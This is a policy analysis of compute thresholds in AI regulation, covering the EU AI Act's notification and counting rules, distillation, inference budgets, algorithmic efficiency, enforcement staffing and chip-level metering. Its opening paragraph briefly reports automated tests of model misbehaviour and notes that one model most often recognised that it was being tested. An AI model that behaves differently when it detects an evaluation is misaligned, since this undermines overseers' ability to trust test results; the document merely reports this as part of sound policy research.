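Kaplan's other objection could also apply to thresholds on operations. If a limit covers only pre-training, laboratories will build on smaller models and push reinforcement learning harder, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same post-training and scored their bad behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. The score fell as size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to realise that it was being tested.

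The state laws count compute from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so they give developers no direct reason to prefer one over the other. But a developer who wanted to stay under 10^26 operations would favour whatever training adds the most ability per operation, and in 2025 that was reasoning training. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid the light duties in the three state laws, but a licence requirement or a cap would be a much stronger incentive.

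Total training compute may also become a somewhat better guide to capability again. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Once it rivals pre-training compute, it will noticeably raise the total for the two stages, and models that share a base but differ in reasoning training will no longer have similar totals. Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind expected reasoning training to make up most of the total fairly soon. If that has happened at Anthropic, most of the company's totals have still stayed below 10^26.

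### Compute that the count leaves out

When a model is distilled from a stronger one, most rules don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger Google language model with 3% of its training compute. If a frontier model could be distilled at the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would yield a student trained with 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's upper threshold. That ratio comes from a small 2019 model, so it is only an illustration, but distillation is now routine. Meta trained the two smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one called Behemoth.

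If one company trains both the teacher and the student, the law may still cover the company through the teacher. The problem is greater when the student belongs to someone else. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American work. Distillation accounts for only part of this benefit. Chinese developers also copy methods that American firms have shown to work, buy similar training tasks more cheaply and read published research, none of which adds to the count of training operations.

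Developers also use one model to write training text for another. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this text with GPT-4o took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The AI Act counts such operations, but Biden's executive order did not. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, developers used models to generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is hard to say which of those operations belong to Kimi K2's training.

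Developers often train a separate reward model to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited a general-purpose verifier with part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A better scoring model makes the same amount of reinforcement learning more productive, but no threshold counts the compute that goes into the scoring model.

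Counting all of this would make the total more complete but not a much better guide to capability. Nobody has good estimates of how much capability an operation adds in each of these uses, or of how the uses affect one another. An operation used for a verifier might add as much capability as a hundred used for pre-training, or only as much as one.

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, list four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model instead of starting from scratch, or use much more compute than usual to run the model. The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning but not the compute used to run the model, which requires no extra training.

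### The same model on a larger budget

The best measurements of that last route come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested frontier models with increasing numbers of tokens per task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and a few tasks took 50 million. On software engineering benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

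AISI also estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For hacking tasks at the current frontier, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the larger budget costs $250. The weights and the number of training operations are the same in both cases.

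Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. The frontier's progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a regulator who tests with a small budget would also underestimate the rate of progress. The larger gains for newer models partly support the case for training thresholds, because they suggest that a large budget is not enough to make an old, small model match a new, large one. But AISI did not test Ansari's hypothetical hundredfold saving in training compute.

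More compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The gains are greatest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Checking is easy in hacking, one of the dangers lawmakers most want to catch.

Tools also make models more capable without further training. OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without, and Claude Code, a program that gives Claude access to a user's files and other software, makes the model far more useful to programmers.

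### Where a 10^26 model goes in two years

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a given amount of compute buys. Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. For a model that takes 10^26 operations today, the arithmetic is:

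- after one year, 10^26 ÷ 6 = 1.7 × 10^25 operations
- after two years, 10^26 ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10^24 operations

At constant chip prices, the cost falls from $140 million to $23 million and then to about $4 million. At the rate implied by the older figures for image classifiers, which Narayanan and Kapoor used in 2023, the same reduction in compute would have taken seven years.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three lower estimates: Epoch AI's earlier finding that the compute required halves about every eight months, Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' figure of about threefold a year, worked out from the falling prices of open models. The last column shows how long it takes for an ability that needs 10^26 operations today to need only 10^25.

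| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 4× (Amodei) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 3× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's earlier figure is based on how well models predict text, while Ho and colleagues use scores across many benchmarks, which also reflect improvements in post-training. The sixfold figure is probably more relevant to a law about what models can do. It could be too low, though, because Ho and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of training compute, which McCandlish says have been too high for Claude. If the overestimates have grown over time, efficiency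 has improved faster than outside estimates show.

The last column also shows that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would offset between 15 and 27 months of progress. But a frontier model may take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model that took 5 × 10^25 in 2026, which would fit the disclosure, could be matched a year later with 8 × 10^24, which is already below the lower threshold. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow.

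All of these figures describe how much less compute it now takes to reach a fixed level of ability. Frontier companies have mostly used better methods to build stronger models rather than to match old ones with less compute, so a threshold can still cover each new generation if the companies also keep increasing the compute used in each training run. Until this year, it was fairly safe to assume they would.

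### Do the largest runs still mark the frontier?

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what happens when people use a model. Most of this has held up. More compute did not mean more capability in the case of GPT-4.5 and o3, the sixfold gains are not stable, and AISI has measured the effect of a larger inference budget.

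Hooker also observed that few models in use at the time met the criteria. That is no longer true at 10^25, which about eighteen models had passed by May by outside estimates, but it is still nearly true at 10^26. Hooker's critique gives no reason to think that scale has stopped helping. OpenAI's pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, and Pachocki reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76.

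Defenders reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Despite their criticisms, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind thought in 2025 that "frontier capabilities will likely continue to arise at the top of compute spend". In September 2026, Ansari also kept training thresholds as a first screen but denied that they could be the whole regulatory regime.

If "the top of compute spend" means the largest single run, the disclosure counts heavily against the reply. Some of the models that moved the frontier in 2026 came from runs below 10^26, while the models known to be above it in May included GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn almost a year earlier. Four of the 2026 Claude models have reported scores between 169.9 and 179.4 on Anthropic's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. A threshold that catches GPT-4.5 but misses even one of those four is a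 poor screen for capability. The best remaining defence of 10^26 is that Anthropic's unreleased models, or its rivals' models, may have taken far more compute, and only the companies know whether they did.

The reply is stronger for a threshold of 10^25. If a good number of Claude models fall between the two figures, as McCandlish implies, the lower threshold would cover many of the models the higher one misses. It would also cover models well behind the frontier, which is acceptable for a duty to report but much less so for a licence. Regulators would also need to lower it again fairly soon.

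The argument that compute still tracks capability is strongest when applied to companies. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use enormous amounts of it. Chinese laboratories are short of chips and are also behind. The companies with the most computing power probably still build the best models, but they use a growing share of that power for work around the final training run, which a threshold on the run itself does not count.

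## Can a compute rule be measured, enforced and kept up to date?

Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude until Anthropic published its figures, so a rule based on training compute depends heavily on what developers report. The European Union has the most detailed procedure for collecting those reports. A developer estimates its model's training compute, notifies the European Commission if the total will exceed 10^25 operations, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

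### From estimate to notice

Larkspur, the invented company from the earlier comparison, plans a model that will take 4 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise providers to estimate the compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they book their chips at that stage. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

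The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieve:

- 20,000 chips × 5 million seconds (58 days) × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method is the rule of thumb described earlier, which multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. It suits dense models, which use every weight on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. If a model uses a tenth of its weights for each token, the formula overstates its compute about tenfold unless the developer counts only the active weights.

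Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission expects providers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals for as long as the model exists.

Larkspur has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25, which may be before training starts. It gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. But a company's plans can change, and it isn't obvious how sure it has to be that it will pass the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed starting the duty when a developer commits resources to pre-training and further clarifying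 what counts as reasonable certainty.

### What goes into the total

The Commission generally wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues proposed starting from the compute that directly changes the weights of the released model, with exclusions based on clear criteria. The table applies the Commission's approach to Larkspur, using invented amounts.

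| Larkspur's work | Operations | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Using another model to write private training text, nine-tenths of which Larkspur discards | 4 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded text |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| An abandoned pre-training run | 6 × 10^24 | Probably not, unless the final model starts from its weights |
| Training a reward model to score attempts | 2 × 10^24 | No |
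| Safety tests | 1 × 10^24 | No |
| Research experiments | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| **Total used** | **6.0 × 10^25** | **4.0 × 10^25 counted** |

The official total excludes the abandoned run and the experiments because they help the final model only through what Larkspur's staff learned from them. Counting such work would be difficult, since the lessons from one experiment may improve every model the company makes afterwards. But excluding it leaves out much of the research that, according to Kaplan, has driven recent progress.

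The Commission's total, like those in most such rules, leaves out the compute that trained a stronger model used for distillation. It also leaves out the compute used to generate text that is already public, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that text from other text on the internet.

The Commission rarely has to decide whether an updated model counts as new, because it treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. If Larkspur does more reinforcement learning a year after release, it adds the operations used to the model's existing total.

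### When another company changes the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, with duties of its own, if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more operations than training a small one on the same text.

Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and spends about $5.6 million improving it with 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The firm doesn't become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original model's compute, or 10^25 operations. If it used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, it would become a provider and have to notify the Commission and manage systemic risks, although its technical documentation would need to cover only its changes.

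The answer also depends on whether the firm knows the original developer's compute total. If the developer hasn't disclosed it and the firm can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24, and the same change would then make the firm a provider.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. That protects small firms, but the threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute looks too high to identify significant changes. The reasoning training that separated o1 from GPT-4o probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, and the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero's gains in mathematics took about a fifth. If other companies had made those improvements, they would have stayed below the threshold. The Commission calls the threshold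 indicative and says it may change, so it could still treat such a company as a provider.

### Contesting the presumption

Passing 10^25 creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Larkspur can rebut it by showing that its model will lag well behind the leaders. Larkspur has to send the evidence with its notice, possibly before the model exists, so it would rely on forecast test scores and details such as the number of weights.

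Larkspur bears the burden of proof, and a total four times the threshold would count against it because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the limit. Larkspur can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The duties apply until the Commission tells Larkspur that it has accepted the company's argument. After that, Larkspur must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

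The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of weights, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

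Designation could cover some models that a compute threshold misses, such as strong distilled models. But officials must find the model first, and the provider's duties begin only when officials notify it of their decision.

### The Commission's first year

For the first year the European Commission relied on informal meetings, which it calls "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. Mondaq's *The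 European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the copyright group at more than thirty and notes that officials can evaluate a model themselves if the answers are inadequate.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in Europe, had found officials very cooperative before August.

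As of early December, the European Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold or changed the threshold. It also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that, as its *Article 52* page shows, the Act requires. Without that list, the public can't tell which models have passed 10^25, which providers have contested their classification, or whether any provider failed to notify the Commission.

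Limited staff may be part of the explanation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July on the size of the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission also has some outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts, an Oxford computer scientist as lead adviser, and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* dates that meeting to 23 November.

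Thirty-six people can probably handle ten companies, though they could not do detailed tests of every new version of every model.

### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast assumes that the world's compute for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that developers will spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release, and that they will divide that training compute between large and small models much as they have since 2017. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar approach but starts from investment in the largest training run.

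| Estimate | Date it refers to | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data, cited by Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| CSIS, from Epoch AI's estimates | May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's forecast | Start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |
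| Epoch AI's forecast | Start of 2030 | Not given here | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The first two rows can't both be running totals from the same list, because a running total doesn't fall. CSIS may have used a narrower list, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimates. This discrepancy already makes it hard to tell from public data how many models a law covers.

Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but CSIS found only three in May. Some large models are probably missing from the count because their developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate their compute. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecasts also assumed too much growth in individual runs. They relied on patterns from before developers shifted so much compute to experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users.

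Even the lower end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25, 103 models, would strain the Commission. Its present 36 staff would each have about three models to supervise, or nearly five if there were 165. The number could be lower, because the Act doesn't cover models not offered in Europe and a provider can contest its classification. It could be higher if many companies modify existing models heavily enough to become providers.

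### A fixed number or a moving one

A fixed threshold is easy to apply because a developer only needs to know its own total compute. But it goes out of date, and the United States revised its export thresholds for computers seven times in eight years. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, worry that a fixed threshold could also push developers away from compute-heavy designs, or lead them to stop training at the threshold and release a model that would have made fewer errors with more training. Both effects seem unlikely unless crossing the threshold means waiting for a licence. *Beyond FLOPs* accepts that AI law needs bright lines, because a test with many qualitative criteria would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them.

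Their article also describes a federal rule that uses compute figures but doesn't apply to developers in the United States. Since January 2025, the Treasury has prohibited certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. It also requires notice of some investments in systems trained with more than 10^23 operations.

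A moving threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, and it is close to Erben and colleagues' recommendation that thresholds cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

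A developer's duties would then depend on a compute total that a rival keeps secret. If the guess that Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 operations is right, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^26 and would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. A single enormous run could exempt many good models, even if the model it produced was disappointing. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by collecting totals confidentially and publishing a new threshold each year, but it would need a lower, fixed one to decide who had to report.

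A threshold that rises as companies train larger models also stops covering older models, even if they are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because other companies have trained bigger ones.

Legislators could instead write a yearly adjustment into the law, but they would have to decide what the adjustment was for. Suppose the EU had started at 10^25 in August 2024:

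- If it had raised the line 4.5-fold a year to keep pace with the growth of frontier training runs, the line would have reached 2 × 10^26 by August 2026.
- If it had cut the line sixfold a year to offset better algorithms and keep covering the same abilities, the line would have fallen to 2.8 × 10^23.

These figures differ by a factor of about 700. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models at the time, which favours the first approach. But the first threshold would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier.

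*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. Raising it in 2025 would have been a mistake for the same reason. Because the Commission did not raise the threshold, the EU still has the figure that Anthropic now recommends for the United States.

The Commission could still change the number fairly quickly by adopting a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. A full amendment takes longer. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, in November 2025. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) records that it came into force on 27 July 2026. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the compute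 needed for a given ability falls by more than two-thirds in those eight months.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. It can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature would have to enact it. The review will be the first since Anthropic's disclosure, and the department will need better figures than those available to the public.

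### Checking the figures

The European, American and British arrangements have all relied on companies' self-reported figures. Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported compute total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Erben and colleagues noted that, of the leading developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

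Officials can start by comparing a developer's two estimates of training compute. If the formula based on chips gives 4 × 10^25 operations and the one based on weights and tokens gives 10^25, they can ask the developer to explain the difference. Erben and colleagues list this comparison among their methods, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters. Whistleblowers and monitoring matter more for runs that a company never declares, because officials have no estimates to compare.

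Cloud companies' billing records offer a separate check, which Ansari rates as usable now, but they don't show how hard the chips worked. Seven million H100 chip-hours give about 7.6 × 10^24 operations at 30% of peak speed and 1.26 × 10^25 at 50%, which fall on opposite sides of the EU line. The most those chip-hours could give is 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, because the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision. Officials can therefore use an invoice to confirm that a customer stayed below the line or to decide whether to ask for its training logs.

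Records from one cloud company miss work that a customer does elsewhere. Governments could require cloud companies to verify their large customers and raise an alert when a customer approaches a set number of chip-hours, but governments would still have to combine records from several companies to find a customer's total use.

Ansari reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were AI training, and the classifiers were wrong about 5% of each kind of job, they would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495. Ignoring all jobs below a few million chip-hours would remove most of the false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

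Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre that its owner hasn't declared. But without other evidence, neither heat nor electricity use can distinguish a frontier training run from a climate simulation of the same size.

The most ambitious idea is to put a meter on the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that entered and left the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip by an amount that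 is still unknown.

A meter would record operations that the EU's rule doesn't count. Larkspur's chips would record 6 × 10^25 operations, of which only 4 × 10^25 count under the rule, and officials would need the company's records to work out the difference. This is less of a problem for an international cap, since a treaty could limit a chip's total use regardless of purpose.

For a duty to report, company figures backed by invoices, logs and occasional inspections are probably adequate. The developers are few and well known, and by filing a false report they would risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover to avoid fairly modest paperwork. They would have far more reason to cheat under a licence or a cap, and rival governments would have little reason to trust each other's reports. Ansari argues that meters for a treaty would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could see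 that someone had tampered with them, which is how nuclear inspectors use their seals.

Even that standard is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to get it into wide enough use. If they had started in December 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and the millions of AI chips already in data centres would still have no meters.
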